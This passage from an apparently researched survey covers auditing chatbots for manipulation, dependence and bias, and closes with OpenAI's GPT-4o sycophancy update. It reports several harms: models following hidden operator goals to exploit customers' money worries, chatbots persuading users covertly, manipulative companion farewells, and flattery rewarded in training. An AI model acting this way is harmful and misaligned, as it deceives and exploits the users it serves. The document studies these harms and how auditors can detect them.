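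Individual verdicts are also unstable. The researchers reworded 18 messages in three ways each without changing the meaning, and the verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons (21.9%). The changes went about equally in both directions, so they should largely cancel out in a model's average, but one reply is not enough evidence to accuse a company. In the larger of two checks, the judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 87% of the time. For flattery, the figures were 70% and 90%.

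Scores from opening messages carried over reasonably well to longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates on 229 conversations of two to five turns, which the researchers have kept private so that developers can't train on them.

### Finding a hidden sales goal

Manipulation can also come from the operator, a business that puts someone else's model on its website and gives the model instructions that customers never see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and who mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When the operator's instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

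The researchers wrote 540 such choices and tested 15 models. They recorded which option each model normally recommended, then told it to sell the other one, the operator's option. In half of the messages, the customer disclosed a difficulty, such as anxiety or lack of money. In the other half, the customer said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Fourteen of the models promoted the operator's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted it in at most about 2% of replies. Among the nine open models, the share of replies promoting the operator's option rose from 14% to 54%.

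Jiang and colleagues then asked whether an auditor who sees only the conversation could tell exploitation from ordinary salesmanship. They trained small language models to make this distinction, using replies from the open models. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, the best detector was right 79% of the time when it saw only the reply, and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. General-purpose models that were simply asked the question averaged at most 62%. The detector was least reliable for the people most at risk, since with the open models it missed 29% of the replies that exploited a shortage of money, but only 10% of the equivalent replies to customers who said money was no issue.

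False alarms become a bigger problem when exploitation is rare. In a more realistic mix, 9.1% of replies were exploitative. In 1,000 replies from that mix, the most accurate detector would catch about 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and raise 32 false alarms. If only ten in 1,000 were exploitative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about seven of its 42 alarms would be correct. An auditor could use it to choose which replies people should review, but not to issue fines.

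Proving that the operator is responsible is even harder, because models sometimes push an option without any instruction. When the operator's instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal, two human annotators correctly identified whether a push came from the instructions or the model itself in 56% and 66% of cases. A detector trained only on open sales goals did no better. Given one push from a closed model with a hidden goal and one from a model without a goal, it ranked them correctly 53% of the time. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%, so the detector needs training examples of concealment.

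An auditor who can write to an airline's chatbot could ask it the same question 50 times as a customer who is short of money and 50 times as one who isn't, then compare the reasons it gives. The comparison could reveal targeting that no single reply proves, but it wouldn't show who caused it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

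The study has important limits. The customers were invented, each conversation had only one reply, and nobody measured whether people would follow the advice. It does cite an experiment in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Does manipulation require intent?

A model can learn to manipulate users without anyone planning it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Shi and colleagues explain that this can reward exaggerated praise, because raters find it helpful. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which models trained to get positive feedback learned to target the users who were easiest to manipulate. De Freitas and colleagues could not determine whether the companion apps' replies came from training, developers' instructions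 or something else.

Rauh and colleagues and Shi and colleagues define dark patterns without reference to intent, as does the definition of a risky design practice. A user who stays because a chatbot made them feel guilty is affected in the same way whoever or whatever produced the words. Intent matters more for blame and punishment. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and Rauh and colleagues ask whether this prohibition covers companion apps. An audit can help establish intent by informing the company about the replies, because a company that knows about them and keeps them can no longer call them an accident.

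### Can users recognise it themselves?

Users sometimes organise their own audits, but individuals often fail to notice manipulation while talking to a chatbot. Shi and colleagues showed 34 regular chatbot users 11 pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed sexual role-play, false authority and obvious commercial bias. They often accepted flattery, politeness and long-winded answers as normal chatbot behaviour, and a few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. All were under 30, and many studied or worked in computing. They also had a neutral reply for comparison, which people don't have in everyday use.

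Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether people notice manipulation during a conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to behave manipulatively. Four out of five participants flagged no manipulative messages. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them.

Warnings also helped people resist manipulation without helping them notice much more of it. When a separate program warned people at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without warnings, but they flagged hardly any more messages. The sixth step of the audit therefore has to measure what people do, because an auditor who only asks them whether they felt manipulated could miss both the manipulation and the benefit of a safeguard.

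### Manipulation or ordinary warmth?

Coders may mistake friendliness for manipulation. Friends say "Leaving already?" without meaning to manipulate anyone, and a person who installs a companion app may want a character who misses them. Some reviewers of the five apps praise how real the characters feel. High agreement between coders does not rule this mistake out, because two researchers who developed the categories together may both make it.

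The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues partly address whether the coders' categories capture manipulation. People who had no role in writing the categories also rated all five tested replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. A reply hinting at something unsaid kept people in the conversation without making them expect to enjoy it more. The coders flagged none of the 200 replies from Flourish, which describes itself as a "Wellness Buddy", so they were evidently not labelling every kind remark as manipulative.

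The objection is most convincing for replies that suggest the user is leaving too soon, the most common tactic in the audit. These replies did not make people significantly more likely to want to abandon the app or criticise it to others. But even if none of them counted as manipulative, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps still would.

EUDAIMONIA is more vulnerable to the objection. Its rules forbid a model from using "we" to include itself among humans, and its judge's ratings of flattery often differ from people's. Huang and colleagues reply that the rules are defaults, which an informed adult can override by asking for role-play, and that a violation is a warning sign, not proof of harm. Many users of companion apps have arguably asked for role-play already, so an auditor of those apps would need narrower rules. For example, the rules could let a character say that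 it enjoyed the conversation but forbid it from begging a user who has said goodbye to stay.

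## What do ordinary users find that experts miss?

An auditor who counts guilt-inducing replies must already know to look for guilt. Experts miss some harms because only people with a certain language, culture or experience would recognise them. For example, Google Translate once translated Persian condolences to the people of Lebanon as congratulations in English. The English was good, so a tester who knew no Persian would have seen nothing wrong. A computer engineer noticed the mistake, and other users then found it with other countries.

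*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses 15 cases, including this one, to describe how people discover and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use every day. It also cites a team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, and learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Personal experience can matter as much as culture. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and noticed that the disabled people in them mostly used wheelchairs and looked sad and lonely. Together the pictures formed a stereotype, even though any one of them could fairly portray somebody.

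The advantage comes from what people know, not from being amateurs. In nine of the 15 cases, the person who started the investigation was a researcher, programmer or other technologist. Being affected by a problem isn't always enough to notice it, as the experiment with the manipulative chatbot showed. People also can't see a bias from their own results alone. One technology entrepreneur discovered that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's because they could compare limits.

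### How Twitter users tested its image cropping

In September 2020, a researcher posted a screenshot on Twitter to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to the part that its algorithm predicted people would look at, and the preview showed only the researcher, who had lighter skin. The researcher swapped the positions of the two faces and posted the picture again, but the preview still left out the colleague.

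Other Twitter users began their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that the cropping algorithm was picking out his red tie, the user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, levels of contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. News organisations reported the results. Twitter said it had tested the system for bias before launch, but promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. In 2021, it offered the public rewards for finding further biases in the algorithm.

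Swapping the ties was a sensible experiment because it changed one thing at a time. But one pair of politicians can't show that an algorithm favours white faces in general, and people are more likely to share striking results. A company could run a stronger test before release, using hundreds of pairs of portraits with each pair shown in both positions. According to Shen and colleagues, Twitter missed the problem in its own tests because people used the feature in ways the team had not expected.

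Public pressure is a poor guide to which complaints are true or serious. In January 2019, a user had pointed out that the same cropping algorithm cut off two women's heads in a picture but not two men's. Few people joined in, and little came of it. Small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. The accusation got wide publicity, but they never proved it, and their lawsuits failed. Users of Booking.com correctly worked out that a hotel with the worst mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Hardly anyone heard about it, though the site later lowered its minimum score to 1.

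### Organising a user audit

A company doesn't have to wait for a scandal. WeAudit is a website where users look for harmful behaviour in an image generator, in a way that could also work before release. Its designers first watched 11 people try this without much help. They often sensed that something was wrong with a picture but couldn't explain what, and some of them mostly copied the examples they had seen. The finished workflow has six activities, which users can repeat as they learn more:

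1. **Explore.** The user enters a prompt, such as "photo of professor". Those who get stuck can browse 50 examples based on experts' findings, or see which topics other users have neglected.
2. **Inspect.** The user puts the results beside those of a second prompt, such as "teaching assistant".
3. **Reflect.** The user considers whether the difference could hurt them or people they know.
4. **Report.** A form asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected result would look like. The user can also tick a box to say that the report concerns their own identity.
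5. **Discuss.** Other users comment on the report in a forum.
6. **Verify.** Other people judge whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its writer considers the result harmful.

In the evaluation, 45 students at a US university used WeAudit for 40 minutes to examine Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. They could then use the forum for three weeks. The researchers had 84 online workers verify the reports and interviewed ten industry practitioners about the results.

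The students wrote 164 reports, and 74% of them compared prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until seeing them next to much better pictures of "Indian people". Another student found that the model drew huge houses for white Americans and small, dark ones for African Americans.

The practitioners valued the explanations of who could be hurt and why, which ratings alone don't provide. One said the box about the writer's identity would help the team decide how much weight to give a report without collecting detailed personal data. Several would prioritize reports that surprised other users, because surprise suggested that a similar picture could cause an outcry on social media. Prioritizing these reports helps protect the company, but harms that surprise nobody may be just as serious.

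Dozens of reports were hard to interpret, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the form didn't ask what each picture was for. A stereotyped picture of a nurse may matter more in a recruitment brochure than in a private joke. Some practitioners also wanted a severity rating, and they expected to need new tools to make sense of large numbers of written reports.

The evaluation can't show that the students found anything experts would have missed, because no experts examined the same model for the same length of time. It also had no group using an ordinary interface, so the comparison tool may have helped less than it seems. The practitioners were also reading about someone else's product and didn't have to fix anything.

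### What companies found difficult

An earlier study, *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), is based on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All 12 worked in the United States and had already involved users in looking for harmful behaviour. The interviews date from 2022, so companies may work differently now. The participants were also enthusiasts, and their colleagues were probably more reluctant.

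Finding the right testers was hard. One company with few Asian employees had trouble recruiting users from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree over its name. Half of the participants relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers to find testers. Privacy and legal concerns also limited what participants could ask about testers' backgrounds, although they needed that information to choose testers and understand their reports.

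The results didn't suit the companies' usual methods. When people label data, a company may discard the answers of someone who disagrees with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognises the problem. Managers still wanted percentages, and one manager called a practitioner's more complicated account "distracting and counterproductive".

Companies also worried about publicity. At one, testers had looked for the worst possible output and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. One participant admitted that the business team would put a complaint from researchers at a major institute ahead of one from a community college user, and called this "yelling power". Another said that data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve tests with marginalised communities, but little existed because nobody had treated those communities as users.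 Even so, one participant had built a website where people could try an unreleased chatbot and report problems, so such audits can begin before launch.

### Public red teaming

Governments have begun to invite outsiders to attack AI systems in organised events. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024, all run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

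| Exercise | Who took part | What they tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| Online exercise for NIST's ARIA pilot | 457 people; any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol | Make a meal planner, a travel planner and a television guide break their rules |
| Event at CAMLIS, a security conference | People chosen from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise | Make office software from four developers fail in six categories of risk |
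| Singapore challenge, in person and online | People from nine Asian countries | Find stereotypes about groups in their own countries in four language models |

Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events produce meaningful results, but report almost no figures. More is public about the Singapore challenge, organised by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people took part. A newspaper report on Magzter describes racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages. The organisers also gained material for new benchmarks. A second challenge in 2026 tested whether AI applications leak private data. It found inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

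Participants in "public" exercises are not always ordinary users. The in-person event in Singapore brought together specialists in culture, languages and AI, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Japan's six participants came from universities, research and safety institutes and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). They knew the language and culture, but probably had little in common with a teenager or a pensioner using a chatbot at home. The conference event selected people for their skill at breaking models, but someone who is bad at tricking a meal planner may still recognise an insulting stereotype at once.

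### Who decides what counts as harm?

Before the Singapore challenge, the organisers held workshops where the testers helped identify the three most important bias concerns in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* also recommends consulting people in each country about how bad an answer must be to count as harmful.

Many red-teaming projects leave these decisions to a much narrower group. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. All had a computer science background, 15 were PhD students, and none had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science.

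Their choices were often personal. One concentrated on illegal acts because they seemed more important than fake news about celebrities. Another collected stigmas by asking people and reviewing the literature, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in their home country. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, so they usually adopted those collections' definitions of harm.

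These interviews mainly describe academic work, not public events or companies' own teams, but academic collections spread easily. If the first team leaves out a harm that matters to migrants or children, later teams that reuse its categories will miss it too, however many prompts they run.

### Problems and possible remedies

Even a large group of testers can focus on the same few topics. In the WeAudit study, more than two-thirds of the tags for affected groups were race or gender, and no report combined disability with education. Twelve of the 45 students said that seeing what others had covered encouraged them to try neglected topics, but the imbalance remained large. One practitioner suggested bonuses for covering such topics, but none of these studies tested that idea.

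Recruiting through existing communities may work better. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes audit tools designed with educators in Hawai'i, and *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites research in which people without technical training led large audits once they had suitable tools. But *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that no fixed group can try everything a user might type. Audits can also miss harms that depend on how a product adapts to each person, according to *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026).

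Duplicate reports arise partly because users are shown examples to help them. Students who viewed more of WeAudit's examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but many of these reports were variations on the examples. One student saw a comparison of "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, then reported the same problem with headshots. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individual reports so that an organisation can act on them. Duplicates are then useful evidence that several people have met the same problem, but they don't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

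Other reports are mistaken because chance can look like bias. If a model draws women half the time, a prompt that produces six pictures will show only men about once in 64 attempts. The students tried roughly five sets of prompts for each report, about 820 in all, so chance alone could produce such a result about 13 times. WeAudit's verifiers couldn't rule this out, because they judged whether a complaint made sense, not whether the pattern was real. On average, about 80% of them understood the complaint. Before changing the model, a team should run the prompt a few hundred more times.

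Verification can also reject a correct report. In a few cases, the researchers all understood a harm that most of the verifiers did not, perhaps because few verifiers belonged to the affected group. Suppose one person in ten would recognise a certain harm, and five people check each report. A majority would recognise the harm less than 1% of the time, though at least one person would 41% of the time. Accepting every report that one person supports would let through too many mistaken reports, so the team could instead ask several people from the group named in the report to check it.

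If a company pays only for reports, much of the testers' work goes unpaid. One practitioner thought this unfair to people who explore carefully and find little, but also worried about paying people who only pretend to explore. Deng and colleagues recommend fair pay and better measures of what testers contribute. One company in the 2022 interviews awarded stars and ran a leaderboard, which its testers reportedly enjoyed. Shen and colleagues warn that rewards can weaken people's own reasons for taking part. None of these studies compared ways of paying. For a test before release, the simplest option is to pay an hourly rate for a fixed-length session, as many usability tests do.

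The people best placed to recognise a harm are often those it hurts most. The 2022 interview study compares them to content moderators, who can suffer lasting psychological harm. The WeAudit researchers tested their system on students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities, so they learned little about how it works for the people who may need it most. WeAudit users can mark a report as containing violent or graphic pictures, which warns later readers but doesn't protect the person who found them. Another tool, IndieLabel, asks each person to rate a small sample of a system's outputs and predicts their ratings of the rest, so they have less to read. These studies offer no evidence that either feature reduces distress.

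People may still disagree about harm after they all understand the report. One student objected to a complaint about pictures of angry people because the men and women had very similar expressions. Several practitioners found such exchanges more informative than a majority vote because people gave their reasons. The WeAudit study didn't test whether discussion leads to better decisions. A team can at least keep ratings from different groups separate, so that an average doesn't hide an answer that mainly Korean speakers find insulting.

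## How can harm that builds up over weeks be detected?

People can report an insulting picture as soon as they see it, but someone who gradually stops phoning friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to has no single reply to report and may not think anything is wrong. A short test won't reveal the problem either, because it can show that a manipulative farewell keeps people chatting for another minute, but not whether they will still be chatting every evening in three months.

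Dependence becomes visible when the chatbot is unavailable or the user tries to cut down, and neither happens in an hour-long session. Testers have to compare how a person spends evenings and weekends over time to see whether they are withdrawing from other people. A short test can also overstate or miss changes in belief. An opinion that changes during a session may change back within days, while hints too weak to measure in one session might add up over months.

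### Planning a longer test

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that evaluators of interaction harms decide which situations to recreate, which effects on people to measure, and how people should take part. For example, a university that plans to give first-year students an AI study companion might worry that some will talk to it instead of making friends.

Test situations should reflect what users want and how they work with the system. A student might write an essay with an AI companion, hand it a task, ask it for suggestions, split a project with it or just chat. Chatting seems most likely to replace time with friends, so a test limited to coursework would miss the main risk.

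Evaluators choose what to measure by writing down how they think the system's behaviour affects people. For example, they might suppose that when the companion answers warmly at two in the morning, the student feels less need for company and so goes out less. They can then measure each step, using the warmth of the replies, a loneliness questionnaire, and hours spent with other people. The university could also switch the companion off for two days and see how students cope.

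Evaluators can run experiments, study chat logs or simulate users. Logs record ordinary use on a huge scale, but they rarely reveal what caused a change, and companies keep most of them private. Experiments can establish causes, but they are expensive, and most platforms for them support only single sessions. Simulations are useful where real users might be harmed, although simulated users often behave differently from real ones. Once an experiment has shown that a behaviour affects people, developers can check for that behaviour with cheap automated tests.

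### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked people in the United States to talk to ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

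The table shows the four main outcomes. The last column gives the difference in final scores for each additional standard deviation of daily use, after adjusting for people's earlier scores.

| Outcome | Scale | Early average (standard deviation) | Difference linked to heavier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 (0.77) | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people | 0–5 | 3.23 (0.92) | −0.05 |
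| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 (0.73) | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 (0.35) | +0.04 |

These differences are small. Even the difference in emotional dependence is only about 14% of the standard deviation of people's early scores. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so their results leave out any change in the first few days.

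The differences are also only correlations. Nobody told people to talk for longer than five minutes, and average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but people who are becoming lonelier may also talk more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't account for later changes, such as a relationship ending in the second week.

Across all the groups, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month. Since everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show whether chatbots contributed to either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

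The study randomly assigned only the version and the type of conversation, so only differences between those groups could show cause and effect. At equal daily use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The largest of these differences was in dependence, which was 0.11 points lower with the expressive voice than with typing. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier (0.03 points) but less dependent (0.06 points) than those who could talk about anything.

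Even these comparisons are less reliable than the random assignment suggests. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and to the text version for 4.4. Comparing people at equal daily use leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking longer. More than 60% of those who enrolled are missing from the results, some because they skipped three days in a row or used the wrong version. If lonely people were more likely to quit one version than another, the groups were no longer alike by the end. The study gives good reason to investigate heavy use, but only weak evidence that one version is safer than another.

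### Two smaller trials

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their friendships, family relationships and social lives.

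In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to one of four chatbots about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 went on using AI and the internet as usual. After five weeks, attachment to AI had risen by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. Dependence had risen about equally in both.

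The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion with a harmless pastime, while Chandra and colleagues tested whether emotional use has any effect beyond that of ordinary use. Attachment and dependence are also different outcomes. The questions about dependence covered symptoms such as failing to cut down, and a person can be fond of a chatbot and still be able to stop using it. One participant wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night," which shows attachment but not an inability to stop.

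Both trials were also too small to detect effects like those in the ChatGPT study. The Replika trial ended with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other. A simple comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than three times the largest difference in the table. The finding on attachment needs to be replicated, because Chandra and colleagues compared 20 measures and could expect about one to pass the usual significance test by chance. However, a separate question about emotional attachment in the final survey gave a similar result.

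In a follow-up survey four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of respondents from the chatbot group had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. Replika was evidently not very habit-forming for people researchers had paid to use it, but people who seek out a companion themselves may respond differently.

Guingrich and Graziano found that users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe it had helped their relationships with friends and family. But they found no matching link between how humanlike users thought Replika was and their scores for social health. A company that only asked users whether its companion was good for their social lives could therefore get a misleading answer.

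### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Long exposure can also have much less effect than a short test would suggest. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. People spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

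In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

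The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had heard the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic questions on the home page, but 40% still never heard it mentioned. When it did come up, the chatbot typically said only 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

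Rarity explains only a small part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A brief mention in a conversation about something else may persuade less than a whole conversation on the subject. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In a side experiment, they had a chatbot speak well of social media, and its effect on opinions shrank by 40% within three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much, it would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

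Some users noticed the attempt to persuade them. On a five-point scale, people in the covert group agreed slightly more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and were slightly less inclined to keep using it (by 0.14 points). The hidden instructions were restrained. A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but more users would then probably notice.

Velez and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure both how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use and how it affects them. A team can estimate how often it will reach them before starting a long study. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to the chatbot with the hidden instructions added and counted how often it raised basic income. The third of users with the highest counts later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third.

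Companion apps could do more harm than the small effect suggests, because a chatbot can encourage attachment in every conversation, while one with a political goal can pursue it only when a suitable subject comes up.

### What makes long studies difficult

Some participants drop out, and they may be the ones most at risk. The Replika trial lost 15% of its participants, the persuasion experiment 19% and the study by Chandra and colleagues about 25%. Guingrich and Graziano paid a bonus of up to $10 a week for daily use, but a bonus may also encourage someone who feels worse to carry on. Chandra and colleagues paid for each part separately, so that participants who left kept the money they had already earned. They expected this to increase dropout but considered it fairer.

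A year later, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 people who had completed that study. The 35 who did not return were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition in the original study, compared with 47% of those who returned.

Velez and colleagues reduced dropout by assigning people to groups only after they had used the chatbot regularly for four weeks. This makes the comparison between groups fairer, but the results apply only to people who stay that long. A team could also pay dropouts to answer two or three questions about why they left.

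Severe harm may be too rare for any of these studies to detect. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a group of 981 people has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and researchers could not tell from one case whether the chatbot was the cause. They would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a design that doubles the rate of a severe outcome from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

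Researchers can look for harm that builds up over weeks in places where people already discuss it. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and found three patterns: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot for company, and endlessly pursuing questions. These posts can't show how common the problem is or prove its cause, but they can help a team decide what to ask about in a trial. For example, a questionnaire about loneliness and affection would probably miss someone who stays up until four in the morning asking a chatbot about history.

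Researchers also can't try to make people dependent just to study how it happens. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two experiments on political persuasion in which participants knew they were talking to an AI and received a full explanation afterwards. The researchers randomized the direction of the arguments so that opinions would not shift overall. Explaining a study afterwards may not undo an attachment, even though it can correct a false claim. One of the five activities that Chandra and colleagues offered was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, and any attachment that formed could have outlasted the study.

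A safer way to study heavy use would be to recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day and ask a random half to cut down. If that half become less lonely than the others, heavy use was probably contributing to their loneliness. The researchers would still need a plan for anyone who finds cutting down distressing.

The model may also change before the results appear. Participants in the study by Chandra and colleagues used their chatbots in July and August 2024, and the follow-up appeared in November 2026. An update can change a chatbot's manner overnight, as one to GPT-4o did in April 2025. Velez and colleagues largely avoided this problem by running their own platform, which let them choose the models and instructions. Researchers can also test features that outlast any one model, such as notifications that prompt absent users to come back.

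### Do early signs predict later harm?

A team would not have to wait a year to detect harm if a measure taken in the first weeks could predict it. The follow-up by Suh and colleagues is one of the few tests of this. At the end of the original five weeks, participants rated how much they used AI for information, entertainment, company or escape from their problems. A year later, the researchers measured problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with other parts of their lives.

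All four motives predicted problematic use. People who had reported any use of AI for company or escape later scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale. The combined score for motives had a correlation of 0.55 with later problematic use, compared with only 0.22 for how often people had used AI before the original study and 0.03 for how lonely they had been. A company that tracks only hours of use may therefore be relying on a weaker predictor than motives.

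Nobody measured problematic use at the start, so some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives. The questions about motives and problematic use also overlap. The scale for problematic use includes a question about turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, which is close to using it as an escape.

Using this measure to flag individuals would produce mostly false alarms. About 55 of the 114 people had reported some use of AI for escape, but only seven of the 114 scored above the middle of the problematic use scale a year later, so at least 48 of the 55 flags would have been wrong. A company could use the measure to decide whom to ask again in a month, but it is not accurate enough to justify restricting someone's account.

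Intensive early use can also predict continued use without predicting much harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first usually still did. Those who were using it intensively at the second survey also reported less time with other people and lower well-being. But early use was only very weakly linked to later well-being (a standardised coefficient of −0.03 through continued use, and no significant direct link). The researchers measured later use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first, and people with few friends nearby may talk to chatbots more.

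A product team needs to know whether a design that worsens an early sign also causes more harm later. This is harder to establish than which users are at risk, and the two studies of the same participants offer a rare chance to check. Five weeks of emotional conversations increased attachment, but a year later Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the original groups in dependence, problematic use or loneliness. Only 69 and 45 people remained in the groups, so the follow-up could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, attachment after five weeks has not yet been shown to predict harm after a year.

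### Releasing a product in stages

Until researchers have better early signs of harm, a company can limit the damage by releasing a new version gradually. It could offer the version to a small random share of consenting adult users, leave the rest on the old one, and survey both groups every few weeks. It should decide beforehand which results would stop the release. Because the company assigns the versions at random, a difference in loneliness between the groups can't come from lonely people having chosen the new one.

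Large companies also have enough users for a staged release. They would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in dependence. A service with millions of users could even reach the 23,500 per group needed for rare severe outcomes, although the company would need a reliable way to learn about those outcomes. Unlike the trials, a staged release would also include people who chose the product for themselves.

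None of these studies tested a staged release. If a company waits six weeks before giving everyone the new version, it will not detect harm that takes a year to develop. It could keep a random group on the old version for that year and continue the surveys, but it would have to keep running the old model.

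## What decides whether a warning from testing changes the product?

A company that releases a product in stages can decide beforehand which results would stop the launch, but it then has to stop if those results appear, even when users like the new version. In April 2025, OpenAI's own testers warned about a new version that users had responded well to, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. It later published an unusually detailed account of that decision.

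### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

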